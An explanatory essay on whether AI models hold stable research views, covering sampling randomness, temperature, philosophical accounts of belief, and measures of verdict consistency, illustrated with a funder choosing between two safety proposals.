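# Stability of an AI system's research views across samples, prompts and conversations

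## What it means to ask an AI system for its view on a research question

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and it is the core of chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers now ask these systems questions that have no settled answer, such as whether an experiment is worth running or which of two projects deserves money. A verdict is the model's answer on one occasion, whether it is a choice, a score or a probability. A research view is a lasting position on the question. One verdict cannot show whether a model has a research view, because the same model may favour one project and then, when asked again with no new information, favour the other. Stability is the degree to which a model's verdicts stay the same under changes that are irrelevant to the question.

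Suppose a funder can pay for one of two AI safety projects. Both address the worry that defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text an AI system reads, score well on benchmarks and then fail against new attacks in real use. Proposal A would pay people to write new attacks every month and track how fast each defence's score falls. Proposal B would search a model's internal workings for a signal that it has begun to follow an attacker's instructions. The funder pastes both into a chat window and asks which to fund. The model's answer is that A is the better proposal with probability 0.6, and she counts that as a verdict for A. The proposals are fictional, but their format follows *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of paired safety proposals that includes this worry about prompt injection among its example research questions.

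### How a model produces a verdict

The model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It takes the text so far and computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and separate software, the decoder, draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The decoder adds that token to the text, and the process repeats until the reply ends. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different replies of only twenty tokens. An early draw can also settle much of what comes later. Once a reply has opened with "Proposal A", the model is likely to continue with reasons for A, because the text so far already gives A as the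 choice.

A setting known as the temperature controls how evenly the decoder spreads its draws. Written T, it divides every score before the formula converts it:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ is its probability. Hydari and Iqbal apply the formula to a toy customer-service agent with four possible next steps.

| Temperature | Look up the order (score 2.5) | Escalate the case (1.35) | Ask for clarification (1.0) | Deny the request (−1.0) |
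|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

Raising the temperature keeps the options in the same order but makes the weaker ones more likely to be drawn. If we assume, for simplicity, that the verdict on the funder's question depends on a single token and that A's score is half a point above B's, the same formula has the decoder drawing A about 62% of the time at temperature 1, 73% at 0.5 and 56% at 2. If the gap were three points, it would draw A 95% of the time at temperature 1. The same temperature can therefore give a nearly fixed verdict on one question and a much less predictable one on another, and a funder who reads a single reply cannot tell which kind she has received.

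The 0.6 in the model's reply is text that the decoder drew token by token, not one of these probabilities. A second sample (a fresh output from the same input) might contain 0.7 or 0.45.

The randomness comes from an algorithm whose output only looks random. An engineer who fixes the algorithm's starting value and keeps everything else the same can therefore reproduce a reply exactly. This doesn't remove the near-tie, since the system would still have given B 38 times in 100 across other starting values.

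Even at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the token with the top score, the same input often gives different replies because of rounding. Computers keep numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical essay from an AI company, gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ returns 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) returns 0.1. Companies that serve a model process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The last digits of the scores for the funder's question therefore vary with how busy the server is. This usually doesn't change the reply. But when the top two tokens are almost tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, a last-digit shift can swap them, and the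 two replies then differ from that token on.

Thinking Machines ran one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at temperature zero on the open model Qwen3-235B and got 80 different texts. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that always adds numbers in the same order, all thousand texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fastest version of this software took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

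Both birthplaces are correct, and hardly anyone would count them as two answers. Hydari and Iqbal separate variation in wording from variation in what a system goes on to do, and a study of research views needs the same separation. Eighty responses to the funder's question could all be worded differently and still all favor A.

Many users cannot set the temperature to zero. Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model from Anthropic, accepts only the default temperature, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool that passes requests on to different companies' models. A developer's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, shows a similar rule for OpenAI's reasoning models, with a few exceptions.

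Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, users cannot switch this off on Fable 5.1, and the model itself adjusts how much it writes. Mechanically, the reasoning is a longer run of sampled tokens, and Hydari and Iqbal caution against reading anything more exotic into the differences between one run and the next. With reasoning, however, the variation enters earlier, before the model states its answer. After two pages of argument for Proposal A, the final "A" may be all but certain, but the model could easily have written two pages arguing for B.

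Researchers can test for this by cutting a chain of reasoning short, letting the model finish it many times, and counting how often it reaches the original answer. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) uses this measure and reports that correct answers are not always more settled than wrong ones, because a model can settle on a mistake very early. It is unclear whether reasoning makes verdicts more stable overall. It did not in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a study of small open models answering questions about cities. Across ten otherwise identical runs, one 14-billion-parameter model with reasoning switched on rejected a trap question outright in two runs and fell for it completely in another. Those models are far weaker than the ones a funder would consult today. For a stronger model, GPT-5.4, *BrainBench* (2026) reports that reasoning raised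 accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on commonsense questions about social intent and lowered it on several other kinds, so reasoning at least changes some verdicts from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

### Three ways of asking twice

The funder could test the model's preference for A in three ways.

She could paste in exactly the same text and ask again. This is resampling, and any difference between the answers comes from the decoder's draws or from the rounding. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, warns that at a high temperature the decoder picks tokens it would not normally pick, so resampling can make a model look more erratic than it is in ordinary use.

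She could reword the question, changing "Which proposal deserves the grant?" to "Which of these two should I fund?", or put Proposal B at the top of the page. A human reader would see the same question, but the model receives a different string of tokens and computes every score anew from it. A difference between the two verdicts can reflect both the change in the prompt and the ordinary variation between samples, so asking each version once tells her little.

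The funder could also ask her question in another conversation. The model's context is everything it has to work from when it answers: the instructions placed at the top by the company running the service, any documents, the conversation so far, and the words of its own reply up to that point. Fable 5.1 accepts a context of a million tokens, enough for several long books. The question might come after an hour's talk about how little anyone understands about what happens inside these models, or after help with a holiday booking. It might come just after the model has picked A and she has replied that she isn't convinced. She may also be unable to see some of the context. Hydari and Iqbal point out that systems with a memory or a search tool assemble the context afresh each time, so a user who thinks she has repeated a question may have sent the model a different input.

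A model should sometimes change its verdict. If the funder mentions that another team published the results of Proposal A last month, the model should move towards B. A change justified by new evidence or a good argument is a warranted update, and only unjustified changes count as instability. The two are sometimes hard to tell apart. For example, "I work in security and I don't think A will find much" puts pressure on the model, but it is also a small piece of evidence.

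### Why research questions are a hard case

If the funder had asked for the capital of Australia, she could have looked up the answer and ignored all of this. Research varies widely in how easily people can check it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ranks work that aims to make some number go up as the easiest to check. Ordinary science and mathematics come next, since people can check them with experiments and proofs. What he calls conceptual research is the hardest, because people have little to rely on except thinking it over.

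Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, contains all of these. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception, and could grade the agents' work because public benchmarks measure each failure. The choice between A and B has no such benchmark. If a funder pays for A, experiments will show something about A, perhaps in a year, but the funder never learns what B would have found. Other safety questions concern the behaviour of AI systems that nobody has built yet. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that waiting for events to correct a mistake can also be dangerous, because if an assessment of a new system is too optimistic, the developer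 may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

People may nonetheless come to rely heavily on such verdicts. Deference means acting on an AI system's judgment without being able to check it independently. Bowkis and colleagues describe a leading plan in which AI agents first run experiments for human researchers and later, once they outperform people at every relevant task, take over main responsibility for alignment research. The plan in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also has people defer to AIs on strategic decisions.

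Stability matters here because it is one of the few properties that anyone can test without knowing the right answer. The tester only has to compare the model's verdicts with each other, and the comparison can reveal errors. If the model picks A in 62 of 100 samples and B in the rest, and one proposal really is better, then the model was wrong at least 38 times. The funder knows this without knowing which proposal is better. But consistent verdicts don't show that the model is right. If all 100 samples favor A, they could all be right or all be wrong.

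Stability is easy to confuse with accuracy, confidence and calibration. Accuracy is how often the verdicts are right, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer has perfect stability and no accuracy. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, the study of questions about cities, one of the smallest models, Gemma-3-1B, was moderately stable from run to run but scored 40 per cent for keeping to the facts in its briefing, one of the study's two lowest results. Confidence is the degree of certainty stated in a given reply, which can be 95 per cent for A in one sample and 95 per cent for B in the next. Calibration is how well confidence matches results over many questions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a well-calibrated system whose answers with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent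 of the time.

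## Whether an unstable verdict can count as a view

A model that picks Proposal A in 62 of 100 samples may lean slightly towards A, or it may have no view of the two proposals. The argument that it has no view has two premises.

1. To hold a view is to be disposed to affirm it, reason from it and act on it across ordinary circumstances.
2. A system whose verdict flips under changes irrelevant to the question lacks that disposition.
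3. So the system holds no view on that question.

If both premises are true, stability is a precondition for having a view, and the funder's 62 to 38 split is not a recommendation. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) similarly assume that consistency is necessary for having a value.

### Belief as a set of tendencies

Premise 1 comes from dispositional accounts of belief. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, as salt tends to dissolve in water. Schwitzgebel (2002) argues in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* that believing there is beer in the fridge is just having enough of the right tendencies, such as to say so when asked, to look there when thirsty, to conclude that there is beer in the house, and to be surprised if the shelf is empty. No single tendency is necessary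 or sufficient. By the same standard, a model that thinks Proposal A is better should pick A when asked, cite A's advantages when drafting a letter to the board, and fund A when given a budget.

People don't always show what they believe. For example, a man who doesn't want to share his beer may deny having any. Schwitzgebel excuses such lapses when they are confined to special circumstances and give no reason to expect wider ones. A model's silence about A is therefore excused if a company's instructions forbid the model to recommend grants. Switching to B because B is now listed first is not excused, because someone who thought A was better would still think so whichever came first.

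Some evidence suggests that a verdict that flips in one test is likely to flip in others. *PReSS* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) gave 12 open models 19 economic statements from an online political questionnaire, then repeated each statement with an argument for it and an argument against it. It counted a stance as unstable if it reversed. When the models were later prompted or trained to take the opposite political side, the unstable stances changed more easily than the stable ones. A measure of how much a model's answers varied on resampling also identified the unstable stances fairly well, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These results favour premise 2, although most of the models are small by current standards and some of the reversals may have been reasonable responses to an argument.

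Schwitzgebel has since applied his account to AI in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. He thinks full belief involves conscious experience as well as outward tendencies, and he expects no agreement on whether AI systems have such experience. He therefore defines "belief*", which requires only the outward tendencies. A language model has a belief* if it consistently gives the answer when asked, uses it where it is relevant, rarely denies it, draws the obvious consequences, and keeps doing all this unless new evidence turns up. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) is likewise more cautious about ascribing consciousness to language models than about ascribing beliefs. The funder cares about what the model will recommend and why, so belief* is enough for her.

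In early 2025, Schwitzgebel found that ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. He also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, and one reply began with iron and ended with cobalt. He judged that the models had no belief* on either matter, though they did on whether Paris is the capital of France. Newer models may well do better on the periodic table. The breakfast question is closer to the funder's question, because no textbook fact would lead every sample to the same answer.

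However, Schwitzgebel's account doesn't support the argument's conclusion as it stands. Someone can have half of the tendencies that make up a belief, which he calls an in-between state, an idea he first set out in *In Between* (2001). He gives two human examples. Ellen, a student of Spanish, sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when she talks about a man. Geraldine denies to her friends that her son smokes marijuana, but lies awake suspecting it when he comes home late with red eyes. Schwitzgebel argues that it is a mistake to ask what Ellen or Geraldine really believes, because once we have described all their tendencies there is nothing further to find out.

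So a model that flips may be in between, which is different from having no view. How much this helps the funder depends on whether the flips follow a pattern. A model that picks A whenever she asks about next year's attacks and B whenever she asks about the long run is rather like Ellen, and the funder can use its answers once she knows the pattern. If she can find no pattern, she learns little more from calling the model "in-between" than from saying it has no view.

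### Belief as something stored

Other philosophers reject premise 1 outright. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue in *Against dispositionalism* that to believe something is to have a representation of it stored in the mind, and that behaviour is only evidence of what is stored. A person who cannot recall an acquaintance's name may have forgotten it, or may still have it stored but be unable to retrieve it. They also think the mind keeps beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict each other. For example, the philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that the railway ran parallel to it, and that the railway ran east to west. Different fragments become active at different times and produce conflicting behaviour. If language models work like this, a model that flips between A and B could hold one view that it retrieves unreliably, or two opposite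 views.

This is plausible for questions that people have argued over for years, since the model may have stored a verdict from its training text. It is much less plausible for the funder's question, because she wrote out the two proposals this morning and the model cannot have stored a verdict on them. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish what someone has stored from what they can work out. A person who has stored that there are eight planets should confirm that faster than they confirm that there are fewer than 127. A verdict on A and B is like the judgment about 127 planets, because the model has to work it out on the spot. It could still have stored more general claims, such as that benchmarks go stale or that attackers adapt.

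Researchers look for stored beliefs directly by training a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether the statement the model is processing is true. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) accept that probes beat chance, but point out that the signal might reflect some attitude other than belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that an internal representation must meet four conditions to count as belief-like. It should track the truth, respect logical relations between statements, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does. The first condition is hard to check on research questions, because researchers need statements with known answers to train and test a probe, and nobody knows the answer for A and B.

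The last condition depends on behaviour, since a representation of A's merits that never affected a recommendation would not qualify. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, go further and call the internal methods too fragile to rely on without behavioural evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both representations and dispositions to act. So if beliefs are stored representations, premise 1 is false as a definition, but on a question like the funder's, steady behaviour is still the main evidence available.

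### Seventy per cent every time, or yes seventy times

Premise 2 has a different weakness. A "yes" or "no" answer doesn't show a model's credence, which is its degree of belief between 0 and 1. Suppose the funder asks whether Proposal A's attackers will break most current defences within a year. One model, the reporter, answers "70 per cent" in all 100 samples. Another, the voter, answers "yes" in 70 samples and "no" in 30. The voter's verdict changes between samples, but this variation may be how it expresses a credence of 0.7.

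Researchers often read shares this way. In Keeling and Street's example, a model that names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials is supposedly about 95 per cent confident in that answer. Keeling and Street doubt the inference because the share depends on settings that have nothing to do with the model's beliefs. If the voter's verdict rests on a single token and the voter answers "yes" 70 times in 100 at temperature 1, it will answer "yes" about 84 times at temperature 0.5 and about 60 times at temperature 2. Nobody would say that changing the temperature had changed the model's mind about prompt injection.

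Keeling and Street consider the reply that temperature 1, with no rule excluding unlikely tokens, might be the natural setting because it reproduces the probabilities the model learned in training. But even at that setting, they find no account of why the share should match a credence. Reading the probability of the "yes" token directly doesn't solve the problem. "Sure" and "absolutely" also mean yes, "probably" means something weaker, and there is no obvious way to combine 70 per cent on "yes" with 12 per cent on "probably". Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

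A model's reported confidence may also be unreliable. The model may answer "70 per cent" to every question, and any single figure is a random draw. Keeling and Street allow that a tight cluster would be better evidence, for example if nearly all of 100 replies fell between 93 and 97 per cent. They consider it plausible but unproven that language models have credences at all.

The two cases are easier to tell apart by what a model does with its answer than by the share of samples that give that answer. Suppose each model can buy a ticket that pays $100 if A's attackers succeed. A model that has a credence of 0.7 and maximizes expected return will pay up to $70 in every conversation. A model that is certain in every sample, but whose answer varies, will pay almost $100 in 70 conversations and nothing in the other 30. Its average is still about $70, but it would not price the ticket at $70 in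 any single conversation.

Voting also wastes the information. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for 70 per cent of a large set of yes-or-no questions. A forecaster who knows only this should answer "yes" to all of them and will be right 70 per cent of the time. One who answers "yes" at random 70 per cent of the time will be right 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58).

Schwitzgebel makes a related point about Geraldine, who is confident of one thing about her son at lunch and of the opposite at two in the morning. No single level of confidence, such as 60 per cent, describes her view of him.

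The funder can check which kind of voter she has by asking for a probability in every sample. If the model picks A 62 times and B 38 times but puts A's chances at around 0.6 throughout, its credence is steady and only the forced choice flips. Premise 2 is false of that model, which does have a view, namely that the proposals are close and A is slightly ahead. If it is 95 per cent sure of A in some samples and 95 per cent sure of B in others, premise 2 stands. (The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory sets a stricter standard for outright belief, a credence that stays high as new information arrives.)

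### People also change their answers

In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a fictional dialogue on a statistics blog, an audience member objects to any talk of language models having beliefs.

The speaker replies that it isn't clear what people believe either, since the answer depends on how a researcher asks. Political scientists have argued about this since the 1960s.

In 1964 Philip Converse reported on surveys that asked the same Americans the same policy questions about two years apart. About thirteen people in twenty took the same side both times, when ten would have done so by chance. Answers four years apart matched about as often as answers two years apart, whereas they should have matched less often if opinions had been drifting. On one abstract question, about the roles of government and private business, the results almost perfectly fitted a simple model in which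 some people had fixed opinions and everyone else answered as if tossing a coin. Converse concluded that much of the public had no real opinion on such issues, only what political scientists came to call non-attitudes. This is the precondition argument applied to people. He also noted that someone tossing a coin will give the same answer three times in a row in one case out of four, so a funder who gets "A" three times in a row has learned little.

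Other researchers replied that people have stable "true attitudes" and that vague survey questions measure them imprecisely. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, reject both positions. They argue that most people have reasons, or "considerations", on both sides of most issues. When an interviewer asks a question, people average over the considerations that come to mind, and recent thoughts come to mind more easily. One teacher in their data emphatically wanted more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention education.

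Zaller and Feldman's evidence comes from a 1987 survey that asked people what went through their minds as they answered. Interviewers told some respondents to stop and think before choosing, and about three quarters of that group showed some conflict on each issue. The balance of what people mentioned also predicted their answers, with an average correlation of about 0.7 when they gave their reasons after answering and about 0.4 when they gave them before. The lower figure is safer, since people who have just answered may look for reasons to justify themselves. Zaller and Feldman concede that neither figure proves that the considerations caused the answers.

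The theory applies fairly naturally to the funder's model. Its training text contained arguments for work like A and for work like B. The wording of her question makes some of these arguments more likely to appear, and the verdict follows from the ones the model happens to write down. If so, a flip means that the model has reasons on both sides and no settled way of weighing them. She could test this by having the model list its considerations before it chooses. If the list is much the same in every sample and only the weighing changes, she has learned something useful about the proposals even without a verdict.

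The comparison has limits. The teacher had lived through a month of news between the interviews, whereas two samples can start from the same text. Survey answers may also miss opinions that people hold. Looking back on the book in which he developed the theory, Zaller still thinks the sampling model is sound, but says he underrated opinions that citizens may be unable to express when surveyed. A model's one-line verdicts could miss something similar.

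### What would hold the view

Premise 2 refers to "a system", which could mean several things in a chat service. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists four that the philosopher David Chalmers considers: the trained model, the hardware running it, a virtual instance of the model that may be spread over many machines, and a thread, which carries one conversation from machine to machine. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares the virtual options to an online shopping cart, which keeps its contents even though no single computer holds it.

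In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours the view that a user talks to a thread, the entity present in one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" to the thread. If he is right, resampling cannot show a change of view, because each of the funder's 100 samples starts a new thread. A split of 62 verdicts for A and 38 for B would then be disagreement among threads. A view would be unstable only if a single thread picked A and then, with no new argument, picked B. But a thread's view may rest only on one early random draw by the decoder.

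If the trained model holds the view, resampling is the right test. A third candidate for the holder of the view is the persona, the character that a model plays. Companies train their models to play a particular assistant, and users can ask for other characters. The same persona can appear in millions of conversations, and it can disappear halfway through one when a user asks for a hostile grant reviewer. Answers from a hundred fresh conversations with the ordinary assistant should count as evidence about the assistant's view, but what the model writes as the reviewer should not, just as an actor's lines aren't evidence of what he believes.

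Congdon thinks the search for the right candidate is a dead end. Most decisions don't require finishing it, because the intended use determines what to test. The funder will open a new conversation next month, and a colleague at another foundation will open his own. Both need to know what the model, in its usual persona, tends to answer in new conversations. They can't learn that from a view confined to one conversation, even if Chalmers is right that threads have views.

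### Stable answers without a view

A program can easily give perfectly stable answers without holding any view. One that stores a single question and its answer would return "A" every time the funder types "Should I fund A or B?". It would return nothing if she typed "B or A?" or asked what would follow if A's costs doubled. Such a program has only one of the tendencies that make up a belief.

Nobody could build a lookup table with an entry for every possible text, but philosophers disagree about whether an imaginary one would have beliefs. Schwitzgebel observes that, on accounts that look only at behaviour, even a lump of balsa wood would have beliefs if it always reacted as a believer does. On accounts that treat belief as storage, the answer would depend on how the table was organised inside.

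A memorised stock answer is harder to catch, because it can stay the same however the question is worded. A model might always reply that looking inside models is essential to safety, then give such work five per cent of the money when the funder asks it to divide a budget. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses a similar mismatch in people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but tend to act as if they thought otherwise. He classes them as in-between believers. To find such cases, a tester has to give the model a task that depends on its opinion as well as asking for the opinion.

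Some models favour an option because of its position in the list. Moore and colleagues found an order bias in most of the smaller models they tested, including a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. In the extreme case, a model always picks the first option. Over 100 trials, a tester who always lists proposal A first will record 100 verdicts for A, and one who lists B first will record 100 for B. The model does have a stable disposition, but it concerns the order of the proposals, not their content.

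A company can make a model's answers stable by changing a setting. Many decoders use top-p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens, and Keeling and Street note that a very low value almost guarantees consistent answers. In the single-token version of the funder's question, such a setting would change her split from 62–38 to 100–0 without changing the model's scores for A and B.

### What is left of the precondition

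Stability is not a strict precondition for having a view, because a system's forced choice can flip while its underlying credence stays the same, and a system can partly hold a belief. But a weaker version of the precondition holds, in which a system has a view on a research question to the degree that its stated probabilities, reasoning and choices keep favouring the same answer across the conversations in which people will use it, and that it changes its answer in response to evidence rather than wording or word order. That answer can be a near tie, such as "about even, with A slightly ahead".

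How much of this is enough depends on what someone wants to do with the view. Schwitzgebel likewise recommends ascribing belief* when doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand. A funder with one small grant can use a model that puts A at about 0.6 in every fresh conversation, even if nobody has tested what else the model would do. A laboratory that lets AI agents choose their own experiments needs much more, because the view has to be reflected in which experiments the agents run.

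## How verdicts vary across repeated samples and reworded questions

Suppose the funder tests her model by wording her question three ways and asking each version ten times, each time in a new conversation. She has the model state the probability that Proposal A is better. A probability above 50 per cent counts as a verdict for A, and one below 50 per cent counts as a verdict for B. The figures in this example are invented.

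| Version | Stated probability that A is better, ten samples (%) | Verdicts for A | Verdicts for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which proposal deserves the grant?" | 56, 54, 57, 55, 53, 56, 48, 55, 54, 52 | 9 | 1 |
| "Which of these two should I fund?" | 53, 55, 49, 52, 54, 49, 53, 53, 48, 54 | 7 | 3 |
| "Which proposal deserves the grant?", with B at the top of the page | 47, 49, 46, 52, 48, 45, 47, 51, 48, 47 | 2 | 8 |

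A wins by 18 verdicts to 12, but loses heavily when B is at the top of the page. Researchers have several ways to summarize a table like this as a single number, and these can give very different impressions of the same thirty replies.

### Five measures of stability

| Measure | "Deserves the grant" | "Should I fund" | B at the top | All 30 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips from the first reply | 1 of 9 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 12 of 29 (41%) |
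| Percent agreement | 80% | 53% | 64% | 50% |
| Entropy | 0.47 bits | 0.88 bits | 0.72 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Mean change in probability from the first reply | 2.4 points | 4.0 points | 8.0 points | 4.9 points |

The fifth measure, Fleiss' kappa, has one value for the whole table, which is 0.29.

The flip rate is the share of later replies whose verdict differs from the first. The funder's first reply favoured A, so her flip rate is 41 per cent. If the one B verdict in the top row had come first, the same thirty replies would have given a flip rate of 62 per cent. Some studies avoid this dependence on the first reply by counting a question as flipped if any of its repeats disagrees, but tests with more runs then find more flips, so the rate is hard to interpret without the number of runs. A model that gives its usual answer 95 per cent of the time will show some disagreement in 14 per cent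 of three-run tests and 43 per cent of eleven-run tests.

Percent agreement is the chance that two replies picked at random match. Nine verdicts for A and one for B make 45 pairs, of which 36 match, so agreement is 80 per cent. Agreement can be high simply because the model favours one answer. If the funder asks "Is this worth funding?" of a hundred proposals, and the model says yes nine times in ten whatever the proposal contains, any two of its answers about the same proposal will match 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

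Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the average agreement among answers to the same item, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if every answer were drawn at random from the model's overall mix of answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. For the habitual yes-sayer, P and Pₑ are both 0.82, so kappa is 0. In the funder's table, agreement within each version averages 0.659, and the overall mix of 60 per cent A and 40 per cent B gives a Pₑ of 0.52, so kappa is 0.139/0.48, or 0.29.

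The kappa of 0.29 is easy to misread because a high value is usually desirable. Most studies apply kappa to many different questions, so a high value means the model tells the questions apart and answers each consistently. The funder's items are three versions of one question. Here a kappa above zero means that replies to the same version resemble each other more than they resemble the rest, so the version is affecting the verdict. A kappa of 1 would mean that the version determined the verdict completely. If all thirty verdicts had been for A, kappa would have been undefined, because the formula would have given zero divided by zero. Kappa can also be low for a model that has good reason to give mostly one answer. With 95 per cent agreement and 95 per cent yeses, it is only 0.47.

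Entropy measures how unpredictable the verdict is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of replies giving answer i. With two options it runs from 0 bits, when every reply is the same, to 1 bit for an even split. It ignores which option is winning, so eight verdicts to two for A and eight to two for B both come to 0.72 bits. The funder can recover what is missing by comparing the entropy of all thirty replies, 0.97, with the average within the three versions, 0.69. The difference of 0.28 bits is the amount of uncertainty that disappears once she knows which version the model received.

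The model looks most stable when measured by the mean change in its stated probabilities. They move by an average of 4.9 points from the first reply, yet two in five verdicts flip because nearly all the probabilities are close to 50 per cent. A model can also lose much of its confidence without flipping its verdict, as when its probability drops from 95 to 65 per cent. For the funder, the small average change is more useful than the flip rate because it shows that the model consistently regards the proposals as nearly equal.

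### Asking the same question again

The highest stability figures come from studies that repeat an identical prompt at temperature zero. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested language models as judges of other models' output. The judges decided, for example, whether a reply encouraged harm, contained personal information or matched a reference answer. Twelve models, each with three different prompts, judged 534 items five times. The lowest agreement for any pairing of model and prompt was 95.54 per cent. Correcting for chance made little difference, as one would expect, because the researchers had balanced the items between the two labels, which keeps chance agreement near 50 per cent.

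The result is real but applies to limited conditions. At temperature zero, a model with a 62 to 38 leaning towards A will pick A almost every time. Biskupski and Kleber warn that identical inputs at this setting may not reflect the variation people meet in practice. The researchers also selected the twelve models from 37, after removing those that formatted their answers badly, judged inaccurately or ran too slowly. Most of the twelve are now old. Some smaller models, such as Gemma 2 9B, gave more consistent verdicts than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was more accurate.

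At ordinary temperatures the figures vary more. In *L2-Bench*, Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of language-teaching tasks with answers to be marked by a model. Each task has a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer either meets or fails, such as "Creates a complete 45-minute lesson plan". Before choosing the marker, they had four models score 76 criteria three times each at the default temperature, using four prompts. The prompts differed in whether they included an expert's reference answer and whether they asked for written reasoning before the verdict. They counted a criterion as flipped if the three runs did not all give the same verdict.

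| Marker | Reference answer, verdict only | No reference, verdict only | Reference answer, reasoning first | No reference, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.6% | 6.6% | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.3% | 10.5% | 19.7% | 23.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.3% | 27.6% | 27.6% | 14.5% |

The prompt affected stability at least as much as the model did. Kimi K2.5 was the second most stable marker with one prompt and the least stable with two others. Asking for reasoning first raised the average flip rate to about 16 per cent, from 7 per cent for verdicts alone. (Edgell and colleagues put the difference at about five points, but their own table gives about nine.) This is probably because a model can produce different reasoning each time it critiques the same answer, and so reach a different verdict, while a one-word "true"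 or "false" leaves less room for such variation.

These are small samples. Sonnet 4.6's perfect score comes from 76 criteria across only five tasks, so its true flip rate could be as high as about 4 per cent.

Less capable models can be much less consistent. *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026) reports that small models typically gave consistent answers to between 50 and 85 per cent of multiple-choice questions when asked repeatedly. Medium-sized models seemed to do far better. The questions have known answers, so the inconsistency does not come from asking about matters of opinion.

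### Why a rubric is steadier than an open judgment

Edgell and colleagues also sorted 101 flips by cause. In 41, the marker noticed the same features of the answer each time but drew the line between pass and fail in different places. Another 21 came from a criterion that could be read in two ways, and 11 from confusion over negatives. A reference answer helps because it shows the marker where the line is. Providing one cut the average flip rate from about 12 per cent to 2 per cent when the markers gave only a verdict.

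The funder's question has no reference answer and no list of criteria. To choose between A and B, a model has to decide which considerations matter, how well each proposal does on them, and how to weigh them against each other. All of these decisions can vary between samples. With a rubric, the author has already decided which considerations matter and how much weight each gets. A rubric also limits the effect of one changed verdict. If an answer is marked on fifteen equally weighted criteria, changing one verdict moves its score by about seven points out of 100, whereas changing the choice between A and B reverses the whole result. High agreement on rubric marking therefore doesn't show that a model would be equally steady on the funder's question.

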